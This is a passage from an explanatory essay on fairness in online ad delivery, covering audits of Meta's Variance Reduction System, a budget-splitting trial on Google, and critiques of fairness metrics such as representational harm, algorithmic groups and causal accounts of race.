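The researchers also had to estimate the eligible ratios, which Meta does not publish. They averaged the delivery ratios of all the ads that ran with VRS, which gave 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women. This method is somewhat circular, since corrected ads are bound to lie close to their own average. But the figures are almost the same as those for the audiences Facebook had matched to accounts, which were 43% Black and 45% men because it had matched some groups of voters more often than others.

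| Trait | Pairs | Without VRS | With VRS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 18 | Variance above 10% in all 18 | Below 10% in all 18, and below 5% in 15 |
| Gender | 18 | Variance below 5% in 15 | Lower still in some pairs |

VRS clearly works for race by the settlement's measure. The gender results add little evidence because most of the ads had hardly any gender skew to correct.

On average, ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per 1,000 people reached. Because the budgets were equal, these figures largely describe the same effect. A landlord whose money would have reached 10,000 people without VRS would reach about 9,000 with it. Meta does not tell advertisers how VRS has changed their bids or costs, so the landlord would not know why.

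Job and credit ads fared worse than housing ads. The researchers reran the hair-product ad, declared first as a job ad and then as a credit ad, to three audiences each time.

| How the hair-product ad was declared | Share of showings that went to Black users |
| --- | --- |
| Undeclared, without VRS | 60–65% |
| Job or credit ad | 55–60% |
| Housing ad | 43–44% |

Against the estimated eligible ratio of 42%, the job and credit versions had a variance of roughly 13% to 18%, which would exceed the limit for housing ads. One ad is limited evidence about two whole categories, though the pattern held in every repetition. A likely explanation is that Meta set itself looser targets where no court was checking. It has not published targets for job or credit ads, so outsiders can't tell whether VRS was failing for those ads or working as Meta intended.

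### How an ad can pass without reaching more people

Even a housing ad that meets the targets may not improve anyone's chance of finding a home. Because variance counts showings, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a delivery ratio of 50/50. If the eligible ratio is also 50/50, the ad has zero variance, although 100 men and only one woman have seen it. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad, instead.

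The targets also give every ad equal weight, whether it was shown a thousand times or a million. Meta could therefore leave its biggest campaigns uncorrected and still comply, as long as enough small ones stayed within the limits.

The researchers examined how much this could matter using almost 33,000 political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and showings. The 81.0% target for race lets 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 78.9% of all showings in the sample, compared with about 19% if they were chosen at random. The target for the 5% limit lets 39% of ads exceed it, and the largest 39% accounted for 90.3% of showings.

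These figures describe what the settlement permits. They are not evidence that Meta exempted large campaigns, and housing ads may be less concentrated than political ones. The loophole would be easy to close by setting separate targets for small and large ads. Guidehouse could also check whether the ads that miss the limits are unusually large, since Meta already tells it how many times each ad was shown.

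The targets also do not prevent levelling down. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, and an ad would normally appear to 600 men and 400 women. VRS could bring the variance to zero by showing the ad to 500 of each, or by showing it to 400 of each, in which case 200 fewer men and no additional women would see it.

Something similar happened with the hair-product ad. In four of the six comparisons, both groups saw less of the ad when VRS was on. In a fifth, one group's exposure fell substantially without a matching gain for the other. The sample is small and comes from the ad that probably needed the most correction, but the results agree with the simulations by Baumann and colleagues. Imana and colleagues suggest the safeguard that worked in those simulations, a rule that VRS must not reduce an ad's total showings. Following this rule would cost money, and they propose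 that Meta cover part of the cost by changing how it prices these ads.

### After June 2026

The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension, a final assessment or a decision to switch VRS off. The department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, dates from January 2025 and ends with Guidehouse's fifth report, from late 2024. In December 2023 Meta promised to post further reports on its own site, but by July 2026 it had not added any to the page where it made the promise.

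Meta's restrictions on targeting seem to still be in place. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, bars advertisers from choosing a gender or using lookalike audiences for housing, job and financial ads. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), a log for software developers that runs to November, lists no change to these rules. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to online policies, recorded changes to only two sentences of the related help page between late June and the start of August.

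This is encouraging but proves little about VRS. Because VRS works inside the auction, Meta could switch it off without changing any rule that advertisers see. Meta could also have kept VRS and relaxed its limits, as it seems to have done for job and credit ads.

Repeating the 2025 test would show whether VRS still corrects housing ads. An auditor would first have to build new audiences, because the test inferred viewers' race from the media market where they saw the ad, and Meta replaced those markets with a different set in June 2026.

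### Splitting the budget instead

A simpler correction is *budget splitting*, in which an advertiser replaces one campaign with several, each with its own target group and budget. The platform's software then can't spend the women's budget on men, even if men are cheaper to reach.

Imana and colleagues compared this method with VRS, using the same six ads. They divided $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the results with those of a single $20 campaign using VRS. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. Fairness therefore does not require the loss of reach that occurs under VRS.

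Equal budgets don't guarantee equal showings, because $5 buys fewer showings to a group that costs more to reach. Unlike ordinary advertisers, the researchers also knew each voter's race, from public records.

For housing and job ads, Meta bars advertisers from choosing viewers by gender or adjusting their bids for particular audiences, so Meta would have to split the budget for them, using BISG to estimate race. It already has tools that divide an advertiser's money between campaigns, so the engineering should be manageable. The legal risk may be greater, because assigning each user to a racial group and giving that group a budget uses race more directly than VRS, which adjusts bids without receiving any individual user's race. A court might be quicker to call it disparate treatment.

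Platforms could also give users more control over the ads they see. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, recommends that platforms ask people which ads about economic opportunities they want, instead of relying on predicted relevance. Imana and colleagues suggest a setting that turns off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads. Either change could help a woman who wants to see ads for mechanics' jobs, but other advertisers could still outbid the garage to reach her. Meta already lets people search its Ad Library for housing, job and finance ads that were not aimed at them, but this helps only people who know to look there.

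### A state agency's trial on Google

The state agency that worked with Corpus and Koenecke was free to target its small-business ads by gender, and it wanted an even split to match the state's population. Under VRS, the agency could not have chosen its own baseline even if the ads had run on Facebook, because the system's target is the mix of eligible users on the platform.

The agency had two campaigns on Google Search. Google's software optimized one for clicks and the other for *conversions*, meaning further clicks on useful links within the agency's website. Over 31 weeks in 2024, the clicks campaign leaned consistently towards men, who also clicked on the ad more often when they saw it. The conversions campaign had no consistent lean.

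The researchers alternated between two arrangements to include users of unknown gender, whom Google does not let advertisers target separately. The first had one campaign for women and another for men and users of unknown gender. The second grouped the unknown users with women instead. Each gender initially got half the budget, and the trial lasted six weeks in early 2025.

| Who each campaign targeted | Men's share of showings, clicks campaign | Men's share of showings, conversions campaign |
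| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone (the original) | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| One gender plus unknown users | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| One gender only | 52.2% | 52.6% |

The percentages leave out showings to unknown users. In the clicks campaign, including unknown users hardly changed who saw the ad, although Corpus and Koenecke call this version a middle ground. The drop of 0.3 percentage points is well within the margin of error. At the original campaign's scale, it would mean about 400 more women, compared with more than 4,000 when each campaign targeted only one gender. In the conversions campaign, including unknown users brought the audience closer to an even split, while targeting one gender per campaign overshot, so the audience leaned towards men.

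Spending was easier to control than showings. Men's share of spending in the clicks campaign fell from 56.3% to 53.2% with unknown users included, and to 49.9% without them. Google charged more to reach women than men when each campaign targeted a single gender, so equal spending still bought more showings to men. Including unknown users narrowed that price gap considerably.

It also reduced the cost of splitting. Each showing cost least in the original campaigns, more in the mixed version, and most in the campaigns that targeted one gender only. This is consistent with the results from Facebook, where splitting was cheaper than VRS, because the agency was comparing splitting with no correction.

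The comparison with the original campaigns is imperfect because they ran from April to November, while the split campaigns ran in January and February, when rival advertisers may have been bidding differently. Some users' gender is also unknown. The researchers simulated several possible gender mixes for these users, and the split campaigns usually still came closer to parity than the originals. But if most of these users were men, the true skew towards men was larger than the table shows.

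The trial kept its budgets for women and men roughly equal, although women cost more to reach. Corpus and Koenecke recommend adjusting the budgets continually as the prices become clear, which for this agency would have meant spending more than half the money on reaching women.

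## Harms that fairness metrics leave out

The state agency had good reason to want more women to see its ads, because the ads offered help. If the ads had promoted a ruinous loan, reaching more women would have done more damage, but a fairness metric would have been the same. Critics have identified several harms like this that metrics can miss even when the auditor's data are perfect. Researchers have answered some of the criticisms by extending the metrics.

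### When the offer itself is harmful

Demographic parity and equal opportunity are useful only once someone has decided which outcome is good. Suppose an ad for a ruinous loan reaches 30% of group A and 10% of group B. The platform can equalize the rates by showing the ad to 30% of B, which spreads the harm, or to only 10% of A, which reduces it. Both changes satisfy demographic parity, but levelling down to 10% is the better correction here, although it would be a defect if the ad were for a job.

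Facebook showed Black users relatively more ads for for-profit colleges, which would look like an advantage to anyone who didn't know that students at these colleges often fare poorly.

One reply is to take account of what people want. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) describes a university arranging job interviews for three equally qualified students, each of whom prefers a different employer. Individual fairness would require the university to give all three a similar chance of each interview, so it could not give each student their first choice. An older idea, *envy-freeness*, requires that nobody prefer someone else's outcome to their own. It would let the university give all three their first choices, but it would also forbid turning away a much weaker student who wanted one of the same interviews.

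Their rule combines the two. For every pair of people i and j, there must be some alternative outcome p that meets both conditions:

1. difference(p, j's outcome) ≤ d(i, j)
2. i likes her own outcome at least as much as p

The first condition is that p would have been individually fair to i, given what j received. The second is that the decision-maker may depart from p only if i is no worse off by i's own standards.

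A version for groups works the same way. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women use a platform, which shows a job ad to all the men and to the 800 women who want to see it. This fails demographic parity because the rates are 100% and 80%, but it passes the preference-informed version because no woman would prefer the outcome that parity would give her.

This is a good answer to the complaint that parity forces unwanted ads on people, but it doesn't address harmful ads. Kim and colleagues take the available outcomes as given and assume that the platform knows what people prefer. They acknowledge that both assumptions can fail, for instance if a platform estimates a minority's preferences less accurately. A deceptive college succeeds by making people want what it sells. If Black users click on its ads more often, a platform that infers preferences from clicks could show them more of these ads and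 still pass the fairness test.

The preference-informed rule can even leave everyone worse off than a rule requiring equal treatment. In an example adapted from Kim and colleagues, a platform can show each user one of three ads. One is useful to everybody, and the other two are useless. The platform earns most by showing one useless ad to men and the other to women. If it had to treat everyone alike, it would earn most from the useful ad. The preference-informed rule lets it show the two useless ads, because no user would prefer the ad shown to the other group. The paper suggests adding a minimum level of benefit, which would fix this example but requires someone to measure benefit.

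A simpler approach works better for loan and college ads. An auditor can use outside evidence, such as default rates, graduates' earnings or fines for deceptive marketing, to decide whether more exposure helps or hurts people, and then measure the disparity. Imana and colleagues did this when they audited college ads. The ordinary metric was adequate once they had made that judgement, but they could not have made it from the metric alone.

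### Fair advertisers, unfair results

Most fairness metrics test one system at a time, although advertisers compete for the same users. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) describes two advertisers that each choose their audience fairly but together produce an unfair result.

Suppose an employer and a home-goods shop compete for one ad slot. The men and women using the site are equally qualified for the job, and the employer bids for 60% of each group. The women are more likely to buy home goods, so the shop bids for 50% of the women and 10% of the men. The shop offers more, so it wins whenever both bid.

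| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the shop does not bid | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that the employer bids | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of seeing the job ad | 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% |

Advertisers that each bid fairly can produce an unfair result together. An employer may bid the same for equally qualified people, and a competing shop may bid the same for equally likely buyers, so auditing either one alone would reveal nothing wrong. Dwork and Ilvento prove that such strategies exist for almost any two kinds of ad, whatever rule decides between competing bids. The proof does not establish how often this happens, but Lambrecht and Tucker's careers ad fits the pattern, since it reached fewer women, apparently because women cost more to reach.

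An auditor can catch this unfairness by measuring the final audience, as Meta's VRS does, instead of each advertiser's choices. The unfairness is harder to correct when competition shuts out a group that nobody is measuring. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, 50 of the women are new mothers, and the shop always outbids the employer for those mothers. The employer bids for 40% of everyone, so it reaches 40 men but only 20 women, none of them new mothers. To even out the numbers, it bids for 80% of women. It then reaches 40 men and 40 women, which satisfies demographic parity, but it still reaches no new mothers.

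Researchers have developed metrics that cover many overlapping groups at once, but an employer's data may not show who is a mother, and the law may forbid the employer from asking. The platform can check more easily because it sees every bid and often knows or can infer who has children.

Dwork and Ilvento also propose a fix in which the platform picks one advertiser at random before bidding, and only that advertiser may compete for the slot. With equal odds in the first example, the job ad would reach 30% of men and 30% of women. This is fair to both sexes, but fewer men would see the ad and no more women would. The slot would also be empty for 45% of women instead of 20%. Kim and colleagues prove that the loss can be much larger with many advertisers. In the worst case with 100 ad campaigns, the best allocation that is individually fair for every campaign gives users only about a hundredth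 of the benefit they could have had.

*Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) therefore proposes a weaker standard, *compositional fairness*. Each user chooses a few categories of ads, such as jobs or credit. *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (2020) explains that the standard requires everyone interested in a category to see the same amount of advertising from it, in the same proportions. A new mother who asked for job ads would see as many as anyone else who asked, however much the shop would pay for her attention. This is the most convincing answer to the problem of competing advertisers, though it depends on people stating what they want, and the platform would lose some revenue.

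Lending raises a related problem, because most borrowers apply to several lenders but need only one loan. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance of approval from any lender, while half of group A has a 50% chance and the other half is certain to be approved. Each lender then approves 75% of both groups, but after two independent applications, 94% of B have at least one offer, compared with 87.5% of A. Dwork and Ilvento treat this gap as partly a technicality, because the second application makes individuals' chances more alike. A credit score shared by both lenders would be more worrying, because people refused by one would probably be refused by the other too. Checking each lender separately would not reveal either the gap or these repeated refusals.

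### People who never hear of the offer

A lender can treat all its applicants equally and still serve one group much more than another.

| Stage | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who would benefit from the loan | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Saw the ad | 600 | 200 |
| Applied | 300 | 100 |
| Approved | 240 | 80 |

Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants from each of two groups, but 24% of group A and only 8% of group B get a loan, entirely because of who saw its ad. SouthEast Bank, for example, advertised to people who resembled its existing customers, and a test of its approval rates would not have covered people who never saw the ads.

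Meta's VRS starts earlier in the process, with the people eligible to see an ad. This group still leaves out anyone the advertiser did not target and anyone who saw no ads on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. VRS does not count people without a Facebook account as either eligible or excluded.

One obvious response is to widen the base, as the state agency did when it compared its audience with the state's population. This works as a measurement when a census or survey covers the people left out. But a wide base includes many people who don't need a loan, and narrowing it to exclude them may also exclude people who need one but expect to be refused. A population figure also combines the effects of the lender, the platform and many others, so it can't show which of them should change. Comparing the groups at every stage, as in the table, solves part of this problem if the companies involved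 share their figures.

Even a fair selection rule may not help people who hear about a job late. Dwork and Ilvento point out that people with friends at a company learn of its vacancies first, and the company may fill the job before anyone else applies. An employer that waits until it has a full list of candidates can consider them in random order. No rule can guarantee fairness if the employer must decide as candidates arrive, in an order that others can influence, without knowing how many will come. A fair rule would have to treat the early candidates differently depending on how many came later.

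### Harm by depiction

An image search for chief executives that returns almost only men causes representational harm, even though the person searching doesn't lose a job as a result. In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished this from *allocative harm*, in which a system withholds opportunities or resources from people. Most fairness research had studied allocative harm, and *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) adopts their term for it. In a 2017 conference keynote reported by Gizmodo, Crawford said that allocative harms are immediate and fairly easy to count, while representational harms spread slowly through a culture and are hard to formalise.

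One response is to study how a depiction affects people's later decisions. Vlasceanu and Amodio showed that pictures of mostly men made people more likely to choose a man for an unfamiliar trade. Such experiments treat a representational harm as an allocative one, which existing metrics can measure. But they leave out part of the harm, because a demeaning search suggestion is an insult even if nobody who reads it ever makes a hiring decision.

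Other researchers try to measure the depiction itself. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examines software that labels the contents of photographs. It sorts existing measures of the software's fairness into five categories and identifies four types of representational harm that people often lump together as "bias". A single bias score would hide the differences between these types.

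*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) defines stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as *illocutionary acts*, a term from the philosophy of language for what someone does in saying something, such as promising or insulting. The paper divides each harm into narrower types so that researchers can measure the same thing. This should make it possible to label an output as demeaning without proving that it changed anyone's mind.

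The definitions are still difficult to agree on. "Erasure" could simply mean that a group is missing from the results, which an auditor could test by counting women in pictures of chief executives. The 2025 paper instead defines erasing as ignoring socially meaningful differences, for instance by making members of different groups seem more alike than they are. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), which compares definitions of erasure, notes that measuring this version would require examining how simply an output portrays a social hierarchy, or how uniform it makes people look. A page of results could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

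Comparing how often groups are harmed is often the wrong test. A search engine that suggested insults about every group equally often would satisfy parity. If ads that falsely suggest an arrest became as common for white people's names as for Black people's, the disparity Sweeney found would disappear, but more people would be harmed. Metrics can measure some representational harms once researchers have defined them, but an auditor also needs a limit on how often any group may suffer them.

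### Groups that no law protects

Group metrics usually compare groups named in law. A model can also sort people by their browser, typing or pattern of clicks, and the resulting groups may have no connection with race, sex or age. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, calls these *algorithmic groups*. Some are easy to describe, such as dog owners or video gamers, while others have no description that people could understand. Her examples include Dutch insurers that charged more for flats with numbers such as 4A, and job applicants who did better if they applied through Chrome instead of their computer's default browser. The browser example is weakly sourced, since it comes from a law article that cites a 2013 magazine story.

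Wachter argues that discrimination law exists partly to let people plan their lives and obtain basic goods such as housing, work and credit. People can do this only if the criteria for important decisions are stable, transparent, connected to the decision and morally acceptable. The groups that algorithms sort people into often don't meet these conditions, and when they don't, a person can't leave her group, just as she can't change her age. Wachter calls this *artificial immutability* and gives five sources of it.

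| Source | Why the person cannot change the result |
| --- | --- |
| Opacity | She does not know which group she is in or what defines it |
| Vagueness | She knows that online behaviour counts, but not what good behaviour would be |
| Instability | The criteria change as the model learns |
| Involuntariness and invisibility | The software records things such as eye movements, which she cannot control |
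| Lack of a social concept | The group is a pattern in the data that has no name or meaning for people |

Wachter concedes that these groups do not fit existing law. Chrome users have no history of oppression, and a model's higher score for them does not reflect a belief that other people are inferior. The EU's Court of Justice has long resisted adding to the list of protected grounds. Wachter also leaves open when using an artificially immutable trait would be justified.

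The main objection is that all prediction puts people into groups. A lender that considers missed payments groups everyone who missed one, including people who fell ill and could not avoid it. If lack of control were enough to make a criterion unfair, lenders could use very few criteria. Some philosophers whom Wachter cites add that judging people by statistics can be more accurate than judging them individually, and that gathering individual evidence takes time and money.

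Wachter argues that a criterion needs a proven or at least intuitive link to the decision. Good grades have an intuitive link to success at university, but a person's choice of browser has none to success at work. But in the German furniture retailer's data, details such as a customer's email provider and use of lower case predicted default slightly better than a credit bureau's score, although they have no intuitive link to repayment. Requiring an intuitive link would rule out signals that might help people with no credit history, while accepting any statistical link would rule out very little. Requiring criteria that people can control would also be awkward for lenders, because customers could game any detail they can easily change.

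One existing metric, individual fairness, can address some of these harms because it does not depend on a list of groups. If two applicants differ only in their browser and everyone agrees that browsers are irrelevant to the job, it requires the employer to give them nearly the same chance. This handles the Chrome example well, but it does not help when people disagree about what is relevant or when nobody can describe the pattern the model has found.

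Wachter's theory describes a real injustice, especially if many employers buy the same software and so apply the same arbitrary rule to the same applicant. But it does not give courts a way to distinguish unfair grouping from ordinary prediction. Requiring companies to justify their criteria would address the problem more directly than making users of a particular browser a protected group.

### Being profiled at all

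Suppose a company correctly infers from a teenager's Likes that he is gay, stores the label and never uses it. Many people would say the company had wronged him, even though he has seen the same ads and received the same offers as everyone else, so there is no disparity in outcomes to measure.

In 2019 Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", which would require companies to justify some inferences before making them. As Wachter later summarised it, the company would have to show three things:

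1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question
3. that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

People could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. American Express would have had to explain why it was acceptable to judge Kevin Johnson by the repayment records of people who used the same shops, why those records were relevant to his credit limit, and how reliable the inference was.

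The third test is the easiest to make precise, but it may not have helped Johnson, because the pattern could have been statistically reliable across thousands of customers and still wrong about him. A stricter test that required accuracy for each individual would encourage companies to collect more data about everyone, making profiling more intrusive. For the teenager, accuracy is part of the problem, so he would have to rely on the first two tests, which require moral judgement and can't be reduced to a formula.

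Another objection is that fairness audits depend on inferences too. The surname-and-address method BISG mislabels so many people that it would probably fail the third test if a lender used it to make decisions about individuals. The right could still allow BISG in an audit that estimates a gap between groups, because the second test depends on the purpose. The right's effect would therefore depend heavily on which purposes a court accepted.

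Wachter describes the right as applying to important decisions about people's lives. That keeps it from covering every film recommendation, but may also exclude the teenager, about whom nobody has made a decision. The proposal therefore works better against arbitrary grouping than against profiling itself. EU case law now provides parts of it, including extra protection for inferred sensitive traits and a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but does not generally require companies to justify inferences before making them.

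Fairness metrics can detect one harm of this kind, the mislabelling of one group more often than another. In the 2018 test, Facebook's labels missed a much larger share of Asian voters than of white voters. Equalising those rates would mean labelling more Asian users correctly, which would not help someone who objects to the label.

### Whether race and sex are causes

To find out why groups fare differently, an auditor can try to calculate how an outcome would change if a person's race or sex were different and everything else stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this calculation is based on a misunderstanding of what race and sex are.

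In the Berkeley admissions figures, the gap in admission rates between men and women came from their choice of department. In a standard causal diagram, sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department, and only the direct effect counts as discrimination. Separating the two effects requires *modularity*, the assumption that one causal path can change while the others, and the meaning of the categories, stay the same.

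Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that it makes little sense to ask what effect being Catholic has apart from Mass, the Pope and belief in the resurrection, because these help make Catholicism what it is. In their view, the expectation that men will study mathematics is likewise part of what sex means in society, not a separate effect of it. They say that rejecting students for having attached earlobes would be irrational but not wrong in the way that sex discrimination is, because society attaches no meaning to earlobes. A model that treats sex as only a physical trait therefore leaves out what makes sex discrimination distinctively wrong.

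If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, choosing what to hold constant is a moral decision as well as a technical one. In the test of Upstart's prices, the usual approach would treat a degree from Howard, a historically Black university, as a variable separate from race that may act as a proxy for it. On their view, attending Howard may be part of what being Black means socially, so penalising Howard graduates could itself be a way of treating people differently because of race.

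In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues accept that race is socially constructed but argue that it can still be a cause. They compare race to the colour red. If a bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one, the object's being crimson caused the peck, and so did its being red, which is a more general description of the same fact. Race can similarly be a general description of many particular features, including names, neighbourhoods and schools. The paper leaves open which features count as part of race. A researcher must state them, and others can then dispute the list.

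How a study defines the effect of race can change its finding. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, distinguishes an effect that holds everything except race constant from one that lets associated traits vary as they do in society. In one example, a prosecutor decides whether to charge someone after an arrest. The first effect is the difference in charging decisions between a Black and a white person arrested in the same poor, mostly Black neighbourhood. The second is the difference when each is arrested in a place more typical of their group. When Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on political candidates, he found that Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates by the second measure but not by the first.

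Leavitt rejects the view that a credible study must hold everything else equal, because the effect of race alone and the effect of race along with traits that vary with it are both causal. The test of language models as mortgage underwriters changed only the applicant's race, so it measured the first effect. An auditor interested in the second would also have let the neighbourhood or college vary with race. Researchers may choose whichever effect supports their case, so they should say which one they mean before they see the results.

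Even a correct estimate of race's effect would not identify the best remedy. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) points out that changing a person's race in a model is not the same as changing the conditions people live in. An estimate of race's effect on education, for example, doesn't show what better schools would achieve.

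Replacing statistical metrics with causal ones would remove one limitation but introduce another. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) argues that many fairness questions are about causes, so measures of association cannot answer them. But causal answers depend on assumptions that the data often can't confirm. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) applied three methods of finding causes to the same income data. Depending on the method, a causal path that mattered for judging fairness could be present, absent or unresolved. The paper recommends that institutions give causal claims weight in proportion to the evidence and accept "unresolved" as a legitimate result.

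Zanna and colleagues also value statistical metrics because they measure a disparity without requiring a full explanation of its origin. That is a good reason to keep using them, since an unexplained disparity can still be useful evidence, as Global Witness's figures were in the Dutch case against Meta. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) likewise accepts the criticism that technical work on fairness often treats an unjust status quo as fixed, but argues that computing can still help change it.
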